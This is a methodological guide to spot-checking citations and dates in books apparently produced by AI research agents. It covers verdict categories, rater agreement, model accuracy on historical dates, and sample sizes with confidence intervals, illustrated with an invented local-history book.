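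Quotations need a separate check. If the text quoted Vossler as calling the tax "the ruin of the small curers", the checker would search the source for a few distinctive words and then compare the whole quotation with it word by word, including whatever the author replaced with an ellipsis. The checker would also confirm that the words are Vossler's own, since she might be quoting a petition from 1674.

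The last question is whether the source is reliable, since an accurate note can still cite an unreliable work. The librarian who writes as cardcatalogforlife, in *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian*, suggests asking whether the author treats a preliminary study as final, or one dissenter as the consensus. A checker also needs to find out where the source got its information. If Vossler only repeats an older book, the older book is the better citation. These judgements require knowledge of the subject and should not change the verdict on the note. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI research reports, also rated the reliability of sources separately from whether they supported the claims.

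### The verdict and the record sheet

Six verdicts are enough for most books:

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The source bears out every point of the statement |
| Minor error | The source bears out the substance, but a detail is wrong in the text or the note, such as a slightly different figure or the wrong page |
| Unsupported | The source does not contain the statement, or lacks an essential part of it |
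| Contradicted | The source says something that cannot be true if the statement is |
| No such work | Every suitable search has failed, and the places that ought to list the work do not |
| Could not be read | The work exists or may exist, but the checker could not read the passage |

The verdict on the Vossler note is "contradicted". The earlier sections use "unsupported citation" to cover both this verdict and the verdict "unsupported". An editor will want to know which one applies, because an unsupported statement may be true and need only a better source, while a contradicted one is probably false.

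A note can have more than one fault. Sarol and colleagues ranked their categories by seriousness and told the students to choose the most serious one that applied, though the students did not always do so. Baethge and Jergas recommend recording every error. A checker can do both by using the most serious fault as the verdict and listing the others in a remark.

The record sheet has one row for each claim-source pair. Here are its columns, with the entries for the Vossler note:

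| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pair number | 88 |
| Statement | In 1674 the council doubled the salt tax, from two pence to four pence a bushel |
| Source as cited | Vossler, *Salt and Herring* (Hallam Press, 1987), p. 212 |
| Existence check | Found in a national library catalogue; all details match |
| Access | Free scan in a digital library |
| Passage | p. 212: the council rejected the proposal (sentence copied out) |
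| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Authority of the source | Relies on the council's minutes |
| Remarks | None |
| Checker | A |
| Minutes spent | 14 |

The access column follows *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, in which librarians recorded whether they had found each reference and whether it was free to read. The checker should enter the minutes for every pair, including those where the source was never read. Searching for a book that doesn't exist can take longer than reading a page of a real one, so leaving out those minutes would understate the time the whole job takes.

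### Major and minor errors

Studies of quotation accuracy in medicine usually sort errors into two grades. An error is major if the source contradicts the statement, is unrelated to it or fails to support it. It is minor if the source differs in a detail, or the author has simplified or generalised, without seriously changing the meaning. In the scheme above, unsupported and contradicted notes are major errors. Notes to works that do not exist are at least as serious, but they need a separate count in any comparison with the medical studies, because those studies generally leave such references out. Wrong page numbers and other faults in the note itself also need a separate count, because the studies treat them as a different kind of error.

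It is not always obvious whether an error is major or minor. Mogull's table lists the vitamin A example as minor because the article had only generalised, but a reader interested in lung cancer would be seriously misled. Sarol and colleagues also found it hard to tell an oversimplified claim from one that the source didn't support. A practical test is to count an error as major if correcting it would change what a reader learns from the sentence.

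The choice of categories also affects the results. Mogull calculated that 65% of errors in the studies he reviewed were major, whereas Baethge and Jergas put the share at about half. One likely reason is that Mogull counted secondary citations separately, while about half of the studies he reviewed had counted them as minor errors. Sarol and colleagues found errors in 39.2% of 3,063 citations, far above the 16.9% in the meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas. But Sarol's team had added a category for citations where it was unclear what the author was citing the work for, and without it the rate would have been 25.6%.

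### Writing the rules first

The checker should decide what separates one verdict from another before judging the first note, because the result depends so much on those definitions. Otherwise someone who has just found three bad notes may judge the fourth more harshly, and someone who dislikes the book can decide every doubtful case against it. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two AI systems that answer questions from research papers, shows how much strictness can change a result. An automated scorer rated 40 of 100 claims as only partly supported. Of two people who judged the same claims, one gave that verdict 10 times and the other 3 times.

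The rules should answer at least these questions:

- How far back does a note at the end of a paragraph reach?
- How much rounding is acceptable? For example, "about 400 ships" might pass if the source says 387, but "400 ships" might count as a minor error.
- What do words such as "most" and "many" require?
- May the checker infer something that the source does not state outright?
- What counts as support for a statement that something did not happen or does not exist? *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, names this as a gap in its own verdicts, since there may be no source that states an absence.
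- Does a secondary citation pass?
- When may the checker stop searching?

Jergas and Baethge describe a lenient rule from their own earlier work. They passed a citation if an article said that psychiatrists had long debated a question and its references were simply contributions to that debate. A strict checker would have failed it, because the claim needed a source saying that the debate had gone on for a long time. Either rule is defensible if the checker applies it to every note and publishes it with the results.

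No set of rules will foresee every case, so it makes sense to try the rules on about ten notes and revise them before the real check begins. Sarol and colleagues refined their guidelines throughout the project and had the students discuss their differences after each of the first two rounds. If a rule changes later, the checker must recheck the earlier notes that it affects.

### A second checker

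A second person should judge some of the same notes without seeing the first person's verdicts. If the two often disagree, the error rate depends heavily on who did the checking. The simplest measure is the share of notes on which they agree, but this can look impressive when most notes are fine, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

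kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two checkers each judge the same 40 Harlewick notes, and each passes 36 and fails 4. They agree on 34 passes and 2 failures, which is 36 of the 40 notes, or 0.90. Two people who each passed 90% of notes at random would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The 90% agreement is mostly on passes, and both checkers failed only two of the six notes that at least one of them failed.

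*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the same effect. Experts judged whether points made by human peer reviewers were correct. They agreed with each other on 84.7% of the points, but kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, a different measure of agreement, was 0.81 for the same judgements. A report on a book should therefore give the counts along with any single measure of agreement.

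Baethge and Jergas found figures on agreement for seven medical studies, in which kappa averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. Mogull cites three studies in which experts agreed on between 83.3% and 90.4% of their verdicts. Most studies did not report agreement, and those that did may have been the more careful ones. Jergas and Baethge found only one study that reported agreement on minor errors alone, and its kappa was 0.26.

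People generally agree more on whether a source supports a claim than on what is wrong when it doesn't. In *DEER*, two evaluators marked 100 claims as either supported or not supported and reached a kappa of 0.80. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two people gave the same main verdict on 94.4% of 250 scientific claims, but when both found the evidence insufficient, they agreed on the type of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time. The students in Sarol and colleagues' study chose among eight categories, and their kappa was 0.18 in the first round and 0.31 in the second. They were not specialists in the articles' subjects, which probably made the task harder.

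A simple choice of verdicts doesn't guarantee agreement, however. The experts in *NewsBench* also had only two options, yet their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, 88.1% of the disagreements between experts involved the verdict "not enough information". For example, one expert thought that a detail followed from the source, while another wanted to see it stated. Even checking whether a reference exists requires judgement. The two reviewers in the study of children's surgery agreed on 80.9% of the references they classified, with a kappa of 0.70.

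For a book, the two checkers should therefore measure their agreement first on whether a note has a major failure, and then on the six verdicts. Where they differ, they should reread the passage together and ask a third person if they still can't agree. The record sheet should keep both original verdicts next to the final one, because agreement measured after the discussion would always look close to perfect.

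## What do date checks reveal?

Checking the Vossler note took 14 minutes and required a copy of the book. Dates are easier to check because a date like "in 1674" is short, two people will rarely disagree about whether it matches a reference work, and free reference works cover many events. A reader who knows nothing about the salt trade can therefore check the dates in a book about it.

Dates are also a good place to look for mistakes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 language models factual questions. The rate of wrong answers was 37% to 47% for founding years but below 1% for capital cities. Li's explanation is that a model that does not decline to answer can give any plausible four-digit number.

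A checker can compare a date with independent reference works, look for contradictions inside the book, or open the cited source, but only opening the source tests the footnote.

### Comparing a date with two references

The checker looks up the event in two works that did not take the date from each other, because free references also contain errors. Li took many questions from Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia, and compared a selection with other web sources. About 95% of the founding years matched. One exception was Makran Medical College, listed as founded in 2015 in Wikidata and 2017 in Wikipedia. At that rate of agreement, someone who checked 100 correct founding years against Wikidata alone would wrongly reject about five.

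Many websites copy Wikipedia, so two of them may share a single source. A better pair is an encyclopedia and a specialist work, such as a dictionary of national biography, that cites its sources.

If a reference gives a different date from the book, the checker should make sure that both dates refer to the same event and use the same calendar. Li had to reword a question about when "Putnam" was founded, because Putnam is both a town in Connecticut and a county in Florida. A college may have one date for its charter and another for its first students. Until 1752 the English year began on 25 March, so a letter dated February 1674 belongs to 1675 by modern reckoning. Models convert such dates poorly, averaging 34.5% in *SPAN* (2025), a test of converting dates between calendars. A sample should therefore include some converted dates if the book has any.

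### When a date needs an archive

Reference works leave out many events. For Gizmodo's August 2025 article *Why AI Shouldn’t Replace Historians Anytime Soon*, a journalist who collects records of the films US presidents have watched asked several chatbots which film Dwight Eisenhower saw on 11 August 1954. ChatGPT and Gemini had no answer. Microsoft's Copilot first named a documentary about Helen Keller. In its slower research mode, it produced more than 3,500 words and named the thriller *Suddenly*, which Perplexity also named. Grok gave the correct answer, *River of No Return*, on its second attempt, relying on a tweet the journalist had posted in 2019.

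The journalist knew the answer from a copy of the White House projectionist's log, which lists *River of No Return* for that day. Copilot's evidence, such as release dates and themes, could only show which films were plausible. After the article came out, ChatGPT began giving the right answer and cited the article. A checker who now finds that the tweet, the article and ChatGPT agree still has only one source, because all three go back to the log.

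Checking a date is likely to require an archive if the event was private or routine and only one office recorded it. For example, a checker can establish the date of a council vote in a small port only from the minutes or from a historian who has read them. A checker who can't consult the sources needed should record the date as unchecked, because failing to find an obscure event online is not evidence that the book has the wrong year.

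Government records can be wrong too. Ronald Reagan's official daily diary lists him at the White House on 1 June 1985, but according to his published personal diaries and the staff's schedule, he was at Camp David.

### Looking for impossible dates

Some wrong dates contradict something else in the book, so a checker can find them with little or no outside material. The checker searches the file for four-digit numbers, lists the dates by person and event, and sorts them. The examples in the table are invented.

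| Problem | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The source is older than the event | A note cites a pamphlet of 1669 for the tax rise of 1674 | The note supports only the background to the tax |
| A letter is later than its author's death | A merchant who dies in 1688 in chapter 4 writes a letter in 1691 in chapter 6 | His son had the same name |
| A journal's volume and year do not match | A note gives volume 12 (1975) of an annual journal that began in 1950, so volume 12 should date from 1961 | The journal started a new series |
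| Two chapters disagree | Chapter 3 dates the tax rise to 1674, chapter 9 to 1676 | One date is the vote, the other the first collection |

A date that seems impossible may have an explanation, so it calls for more checking before it can be counted as an error. The film *Suddenly*, for example, reached cinemas eight weeks after the evening in question, but the president may have seen it before its release, as presidents sometimes have.

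Library catalogue dates can make a correct footnote look wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model only on texts from before 1913. The researchers filtered books by catalogue date, but for a journal this may be the year the series began. Later volumes therefore got into the training data, and the model picked up information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A checker could make the reverse mistake and reject a footnote about a 1964 event because the catalogue dates the journal to 1890.

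An AI checker can help with a first pass. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 distinguished possible from impossible events with 95.0% to 99.8% accuracy, but these were simple tests in which each event had one clear earliest date. GPT-4.1 also wrongly flagged some early uses of technology as impossible. In a book with 900 dated statements, 99% accuracy would mean about nine errors, so a person has to check everything the AI flags.

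Date checks work even when the cited source is unreachable, but they miss most small errors, because a date that is wrong by two years will rarely contradict anything else in the book. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), most of the years Llama 3.1 gave for historical events were right or fairly close, although the worst was more than 300 years out.

### Comparing the date with the cited source

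A date check is the part of the full support check in which the checker opens the source and looks for the date. It is good at exposing misreadings. When the Gizmodo journalist asked which film Richard Nixon watched on 12 February 1971, Perplexity answered *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* and linked to a published list of Nixon's screenings, which gives that film for 12 February 1972. Copilot answered *Patton* and linked to Nixon's schedule for the day. The schedule mentions no film, and the only Patton the journalist found in the linked documents was a businessman.

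This test and the comparison with references can give different results:

| Two references | Cited source | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Same date as the book | Same date as the book | The date is right |
| Same date as the book | Another date or none | The date is right, but the note does not support it |
| Another date | Same date as the book | The book repeats an error in its source, or the references are wrong |
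| Another date | Another date or none | The date is wrong, and the note does not support it |

A matching date doesn't show that the source supports the rest of the sentence. The year in the Vossler note matches its source, for example, but the note still fails the support check.

### How accurate are models on historical dates?

Recent studies give very different figures, mainly because some used questions about famous events and others used questions about obscure ones. For *HistoryBankQA*, Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta (2025) generated questions automatically from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, so some cover events as minor as the release of a comic-book volume. The other studies in the table used major events from Wikipedia's timelines and year pages, or founding and opening years from Wikidata.

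| Study | Model | What it had to date | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Language Model from 1913* | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2,148 events from 1700 to 2025 | 81% to the year |
| *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* | GPT-4 | Major events from 1750 to 2023 | 77% to the year, 56% to the day |
| Mandal and colleagues | GPT-4o | Events from English fact boxes | 49% for the exact date |
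| Li | 201 models | Institutions, structures and places | 26% if obscure, 53% if moderately known, 47% if prominent |

The 81% is a by-product of selecting questions that a modern model could answer. The researchers kept only the 1,744 for which Gemini gave the right year and also showed knowledge of the event, so the share with the right year alone may be slightly higher. Li's figures seem to be averages over all the models, including very small ones, so a leading model would do better.

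Surprisingly, the models did worse on Li's prominent group than on the moderately known one. The prominent group had only 39 questions, so the difference may be due to chance. Li's explanation is that texts mention a famous bridge thousands of times but rarely say when it opened. Among equally prominent subjects, the models did better on the founding years of journals and universities than on those of towns.

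Models released since these tests are not necessarily better at dates. Across all of Li's questions, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but it did not measurably improve over time among models of the same size. A small recent model writing a book from memory could therefore get more dates wrong than a larger, older one.

According to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of short factual questions, models score almost perfectly once they can use tools such as search. A book written by a deep research agent may therefore have very few wrong dates for events that are easy to find online. None of these studies counted the wrong dates in a finished book.

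### Drawing a sample of dates

The checker should sample dates separately from footnotes, because many dated statements have no footnote and many footnotes support undated statements. The checker numbers every dated statement in the text, leaving out publication years in the footnotes, which the existence check covers.

Before looking anything up, the checker sorts the statements into famous and obscure, then draws at random from each group. An event can count as famous if it has its own article in a general encyclopedia. Without the sorting, a sample from a book about a small port might contain almost no famous dates, and picking familiar events by hand would leave out almost all the obscure ones.

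The obscure group matters most, and research suggests which of its dates are most likely to be wrong. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models are worse at recalling historical facts that people seldom discuss today, especially for regions whose records were digitised late. *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again* (2026), an overview from the Institute of History of the Polish Academy of Sciences, names Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa as weak areas in tests of earlier models. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), a test based on the Chinese imperial examination, models often defined a historical term correctly in general but omitted or invented exact dates, such as when an official title changed. A checker with time to check dates beyond the random sample could choose them from these areas, but should report those results separately.

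The checker should also keep the error rates for famous and obscure dates separate. Suppose the Harlewick book has 900 dated statements, 150 famous and 750 obscure, and the checker draws 30 from each group and finds 6 errors, all in obscure dates. Applying the 20% error rate to the 750 obscure dates gives an estimate of 150 wrong dates in the whole book, or about 17%. Combining the two samples would give 6 errors in 60, or 10%, which is too low because obscure dates make up half the sample but five-sixths of the book. As with footnotes, the margin of error depends on the sample size.

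### What correct dates do and do not imply

Finding no errors in a book's famous dates is weak evidence about anything else in it, because models date famous events best. A book could have every battle and coronation right and still misdate a fifth of its council votes, as in the Harlewick example. Finding no errors in obscure dates is better evidence, since it suggests that the model had good sources or that somebody checked its work. It is still weak evidence about citations, which often failed in the PwC test of AI-written reports even though the models could search the web.

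Checking dates is even less useful for judging interpretation. Durante (2025), in *Reliability of AIs for historical research*, graded answers from six AI systems. They averaged 83% for explaining Chladni figures, the patterns that sand forms on a vibrating plate, but 52% for the significance of the Proclamation of 1763 and 44% for the five most important political events in 1790s Europe. One writer graded only a handful of questions, so the scores are weak evidence on their own, but a book can fail in the same way by giving correct dates for events that were not the important ones.

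Wrong dates are more informative than right ones. If several famous dates are wrong, probably nobody checked the book carefully, because those errors are the easiest to find. They don't prove an AI wrote the book, since human authors also get dates wrong.

The number of wrong dates also depends on how many the author gives. Suppose one book has 900 exact dates and 45 are wrong, while another has 100 and 10 are wrong. The first has more errors, but its error rate is 5%, compared with 10% for the second. A writer who puts "in the late seventeenth century" instead of "in 1674" is harder to catch in an error but tells the reader less. A fair comparison therefore gives the share of checked dates that were wrong and the number of exact dates in each book.

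## How many footnotes should be sampled, and which ones?

For a book with 600 footnotes, like the Harlewick history, a random sample of about 60 gives a rough idea of the error rate. If only a handful of references were fabricated, the sample would miss all of them about half the time, because finding particular bad notes takes a far larger sample than estimating how many there are. These calculations hold only if every note is equally likely to be chosen. The Harlewick numbers are again illustrative.

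### When every sampled note passes

Suppose the checker draws 30 notes and all of them pass the support check. The book may still contain bad notes that the draw happened to miss. If 5% of the notes were bad, each draw would have a 95% chance of hitting a good one, and the chance of 30 good ones in a row would be 0.95^30, or about 21%. A clean sample of 30 is therefore quite compatible with an error rate of 5%. At an error rate of 9.5%, the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%, which is where statisticians usually set the limit. For a clean sample of n notes, the limit p follows from this equation:

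(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The result is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), using a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%. They recommend the rule for samples above 30, but it is still fairly accurate at 20.

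| Notes checked, all sound | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

In a book of 600 notes, an error rate of 9.5% means 57 bad notes. The formula assumes a very large book, but an exact calculation for 600 notes gives nearly the same limit, 55. The 95% confidence means that if the error rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would contain no bad notes. It doesn't mean that this particular book has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability would depend on what the checker already knew about such books.

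*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises the rule for leaving that knowledge out and proposes using Bayesian statistics to combine the sample with earlier evidence. For example, a checker who expects an error rate of around 20% from an AI research agent might count that expectation as ten extra notes, two of them bad. After 30 clean notes, the best estimate would be 2 in 40, or 5%, and the upper limit would be 11.6% instead of 9.5%. Someone else could give the earlier evidence more or less weight, so the checker should choose the weight before drawing the sample and also report the result without the earlier evidence.

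### When some sampled notes fail

If 3 of 40 notes fail, the error rate in the sample is 7.5%, and the checker needs a range around it. The formula in most textbooks is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of notes. For 3 in 40, this gives a range from −0.7% to 15.7%, although no book can have a negative number of bad notes. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends the Wilson interval, which cannot go below zero and works for almost any sample size and error rate:

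(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For 3 in 40, the Wilson interval runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. In the Harlewick book, that would mean about 16 to 119 bad notes. For very small numbers of failures, NIST also describes an exact method, which here gives a slightly wider range of 1.6% to 20.4%. Free calculators can compute both intervals.

In the earlier example, 6 of 60 sampled notes failed, which gave an estimate of about 60 bad notes in the whole book. The Wilson interval runs from 4.7% to 20.1%, or 28 to 121 notes. Halving the width of that range would take a sample about four times as large. With 24 failures in 240 notes, the interval would still run from 6.8% to 14.4%.

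The interval accounts only for chance in which notes are sampled. The checker may also use the wrong method or fail to recognise an error. Auditors call this non-sampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If 10% of the notes are bad but the checker overlooks a quarter of them, the measured error rate will settle at around 7.5% however many notes they check.

### Is 10% or 20% of the notes enough?

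*Verification & Citation* recommends checking a representative 10% to 20% of footnotes for routine work. But the precision of a sample depends mainly on the number of notes in it, and 10% of the notes in a short book is very few. The table shows a 10% sample from three books of different lengths.

| Notes in the book | 10% sample | Upper limit if none fail | Range if a tenth of the sample fails |
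|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 25.9% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| 600 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1.0% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

The advice works quite well for a book with 600 notes, but with a short book of 100 notes, the checker would learn almost nothing by following it. For a book with 3,000 notes, it requires more work than most readers need. Sampling 20% of the Harlewick book's notes would take twice the work and narrow the range only to between 5.8% and 16.7%.

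The share of notes checked does affect the margin of error somewhat, because checking a large share leaves fewer notes to guess about. For a sample of n notes from a book with N, the margin is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). Checking 60 notes out of 600 makes the margin about 5% smaller than checking 60 from a book with infinitely many notes, and checking 60 out of 100 makes it 36% smaller. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, likewise says in its manual for auditing federal agencies that the effect is generally small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the items.

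Inspectors who check large deliveries also vary the share they sample. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), a table in one of its manuals, starts with 18 items from a lot of 19 to 50, 34 from a lot of 401 to 10,000 and 52 from a lot of more than 100,000. The first sample is more than a third of a small lot but less than a thousandth of a very large one.

A checker should therefore decide how precise the answer has to be and calculate the sample size from that. GAO auditors who want 95% confidence that no more than 5% of transactions break a rule, and who expect to find no violations, test at least 58 transactions. The rule of three gives nearly the same number, since 3 ÷ 0.05 is 60.

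### Finding a few fabricated references

Suppose 6 of the 600 Harlewick references are to works that do not exist, and the checker draws 50 notes at random. The chance of missing all six can be worked out by following the fabricated references one at a time. The first is outside the sample with a probability of 550/600, because 550 notes are outside it. If so, 549 of the remaining 599 places are outside the sample, so the second is there with a probability of 549/599. The same step for the other four gives

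550/600 × 549/599 × 548/598 × 547/597 × 546/596 × 545/595 ≈ 0.59

The checker would therefore find at least one fabricated reference about 41% of the time and none 59% of the time. Larger samples do better, but only slowly:

| Notes checked | Share of the book | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 41% |
| 60 | 10% | 47% |
| 120 | 20% | 74% |
| 235 | 39% | 95% |

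A sample of 235 notes would include only two or three of the six fabricated references on average. To have a 95% chance of including all six, the checker would have to draw 595 of the 600 notes. Estimating the error rate takes a much smaller sample. If the checker finds no fabrications in a sample of 60, that suggests that no more than about 5% of the references are fabricated. That estimate would be consistent with the true share of 1%, but the editor would still be in trouble if a reviewer came across one of the six.

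The US government's Make America Healthy Again commission published a report on children's health in May 2025 that had similar numbers. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* identified seven cited sources that did not appear to exist. NOTUS reporters had spent five days going through all 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. If seven is the full number, a random 10% sample would have had about a 52% chance of including at least one of them, and a 20% sample a 79% chance. A 95% chance would have required sampling 181 citations, or 35%.

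Even a small sample would probably have shown problems in the report. NOTUS also found dozens of citations with broken links, wrong authors or wrong issue numbers. If "dozens" means at least 24, a random sample of 50 citations would have had a 92% chance of including at least one of them. These smaller faults suggest that nobody had checked the list carefully, though they do not prove that other references are fabricated.

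For rare fabrications, the checker should run the quicker existence check on every reference and keep the sample for the support check.

### Drawing the sample

The checker first numbers all the claim-source pairs in the book, in this case from 1 to 600. The checker then puts a random number beside each pair in a spreadsheet, converts the formulas to fixed values so the numbers stop changing, and sorts the list by those numbers. The first 60 pairs on the sorted list are the sample. If the checker later needs more, they take the next pairs in order rather than choosing new ones. GAO similarly tells auditors who expand a sample to continue from the random number that produced the original one. Saving the list before opening any source lets someone else confirm that the checker did not swap footnotes in the sample.

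Systematic selection is an alternative. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international rules on audit sampling, describes it as dividing the number of items by the sample size to get an interval, then taking items at that interval. For 60 of 600 notes, the interval is 10, so the checker picks a random starting point from 1 to 10 and then takes every tenth note. This spreads the sample evenly through the book, but the sample can be unrepresentative if the notes follow a pattern with the same interval. If every section had ten notes and the last always cited a general survey, the sample could contain only surveys or none.

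Some notes, such as "see chapter 3", do not cite a source. If one of these is on the list by mistake, the checker can replace it with the next pair, just as GAO lets auditors replace a properly voided cheque. A pair whose source is hard to obtain stays in the sample, even if the checker has to record that they could not read the passage.

A random sample from the whole book is more reliable than a check of one whole chapter, though a chapter can be easier to check because its notes often cite the same few works. IAASA calls the single-chapter approach block selection and warns that it rarely supports a conclusion about the whole, since neighbouring items tend to be alike. Suppose the Harlewick book has 12 chapters with 50 notes each, and half the notes are bad in two chapters but all are sound in the other ten. A checker who picks one chapter at random and reads all 50 notes has an 83% chance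 of finding nothing wrong. If the 50 notes are drawn at random from the whole book, that chance falls to about 1%. The untraceable references in *Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI* were similarly concentrated in certain chapters.

### Chapters, source types and important notes

A random sample can include ten notes from one chapter and only one from another. To prevent this, the checker can stratify the sample by dividing the notes into groups and drawing from each separately. If a book has 12 chapters of equal size, drawing five notes from each gives a sample of 60. The type of source also matters, because a model may cite websites more accurately than old books or archives. Twelve chapters and four types of source would make 48 groups, too many for a sample of 60. The checker can instead sort the notes by chapter, then by type of source within each chapter, and take every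 tenth note.

Results for single chapters are almost useless by themselves. If all five notes sampled from a chapter pass, the upper limit on that chapter's share of bad notes is still 45%. Applying that limit to every chapter would imply that 45% of the book's notes could be bad, although 60 clean notes across the book give a limit of 4.9%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against combining rule-of-three limits in this way, because each is pessimistic and combining them compounds the pessimism.

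The checker can list the notes on which the book's main argument depends and sample a larger share of them. If the Harlewick book mainly argues that the salt tax ruined the port, a wrong note about the tax does far more damage than one about the height of the church tower. Auditors similarly put more effort into checking the largest sums of money.

Oversampling like this calls for a separate error rate in each group, as with the famous and obscure dates. Suppose 60 of the 600 notes carry the argument and the checker draws 30 from that group and 30 from the rest:

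| Group | Notes in the book | Checked | Failed | Error rate | Estimated bad notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the argument | 60 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 12 |
| All others | 540 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 54 |
| Whole book | 600 | 60 | 9 | 11% | 66 |

Dividing the 9 failures by the 60 notes checked gives 15%, which overstates the book's overall failure rate because half the sample comes from a tenth of the book.

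The estimate for the whole book also becomes less precise, because only 30 notes now represent the other 540. The margin of error is about the same as for 39 notes drawn from the whole book. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, from Statistics Canada, shows how to use this smaller effective sample size in the Wilson formula, which then gives an interval of 4.5% to 24.4%. But the checker learns much more about the notes that matter most. If there are only 60 of them, it may be better to check them all.

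### First notes, easy notes and suspicious notes

The error rate in the first 30 notes, where many people begin checking, is probably lower than in the book as a whole. An introduction tends to cite the best-known works on a subject, which models cite more accurately. *Verification & Citation* warns against checking only the start of data that a model has processed, because the first ten items reveal little about item 250, and the same may well be true of footnotes.

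Choosing easy notes has a similar effect. Suppose 5% of the 360 Harlewick notes with free sources are bad, and 17.5% of the 240 whose sources cost money. The book then has 18 + 42 = 60 bad notes, but a checker who read only the free sources would apply the 5% rate to all 600 notes and estimate 30. The difference between the groups is an assumption, based on the possibility that a research agent that could not open a paid source relied on an abstract or on another author's summary. IAASA says auditors have to guard against a bias toward avoiding items that are difficult to locate.

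Checking the notes that look suspicious is a good way to find errors, but it overstates the book's error rate. Suppose the Harlewick book has 60 bad notes. An editor picks 40 notes that look odd, perhaps because a title fits the argument too neatly or the page number is missing, and 20 of them fail. A random 40 would have contained about four bad notes, so the editor found five times as many by choosing suspicious ones. But applying the 50% error rate to the whole book would give an estimate of 300 bad notes. This may be why Retraction Watch found a higher failure rate in *Mastering Machine Learning* than the publisher did.

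The editor can use both kinds of check by treating the suspicious notes as a separate group. The editor marks them before opening any sources, checks all 40, and then draws a random sample from the other 560. If 4 of 56 sampled notes fail, the estimate for the 560 is 40 bad notes. Adding the 20 already found gives 60, or 10% of the book's footnotes. *Verification & Citation* recommends sampling from the beginning, middle and end, plus anything that looks unusual. This helps find errors, but the unusual items have to be counted separately to calculate an error rate.

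### When to check more notes

A checker who starts with a small sample needs a rule for when to stop, when to continue and when to order a full source audit. Manufacturers face the same decision when a delivery of parts arrives. They use acceptance sampling, which means inspecting some of the parts and accepting or rejecting the delivery based on the number of defects. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* also applies the method to records and office work.

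According to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a plan must balance the risk of rejecting a good lot against the risk of accepting a bad one. A double sampling plan saves work by allowing a second sample when the first is inconclusive. The Defense Department's plan for lots of 401 to 10,000 items starts with a sample of 34. The inspector accepts the lot if there are no defects and rejects it if there are four or more. With one to three defects, the inspector checks another 34 items and accepts the lot if the two samples have no more than three defects in total. The plan has at least a 90% chance of rejecting a lot with 10% or more defects.

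That plan would be very strict for footnotes. In medical articles by human authors, about 8% of citations have major errors, and a book with the same rate would pass only about 21% of the time. A checker could use a more lenient plan from the University of York's *Values Used in Deriving Double-Sampling Plans with a Specified p1 and p2*, a table in which the second sample is always twice the size of the first. The checker chooses an acceptable error rate and one that is too high, then divides the higher rate by the lower. If those rates are 5% and 20%, the ratio is 4. The table has a plan for a ratio of 4.11, with a first sample of 5.34 ÷ 0.20, or about 27 notes.

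For the Harlewick book, counting only major failures, the rule would be:

| Stage | Major failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First 27 notes | 0 to 2 | Stop; the book passes the spot-check |
| First 27 notes | 3 to 6 | Check another 54 |
| First 27 notes | 7 or more | The book fails and needs a full source audit |
| All 81 notes | 6 or fewer | The book passes the spot-check |
| All 81 notes | 7 or more | The book fails and needs a full source audit |

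The next table gives approximate results for different true error rates. The last column is what NIST calls average total inspection, the average number of notes someone has to check if every book that fails gets a full audit.

| True rate of major failures | Chance of passing | Average number of notes checked, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99% | 28 |
| 5% | 94% | 64 |
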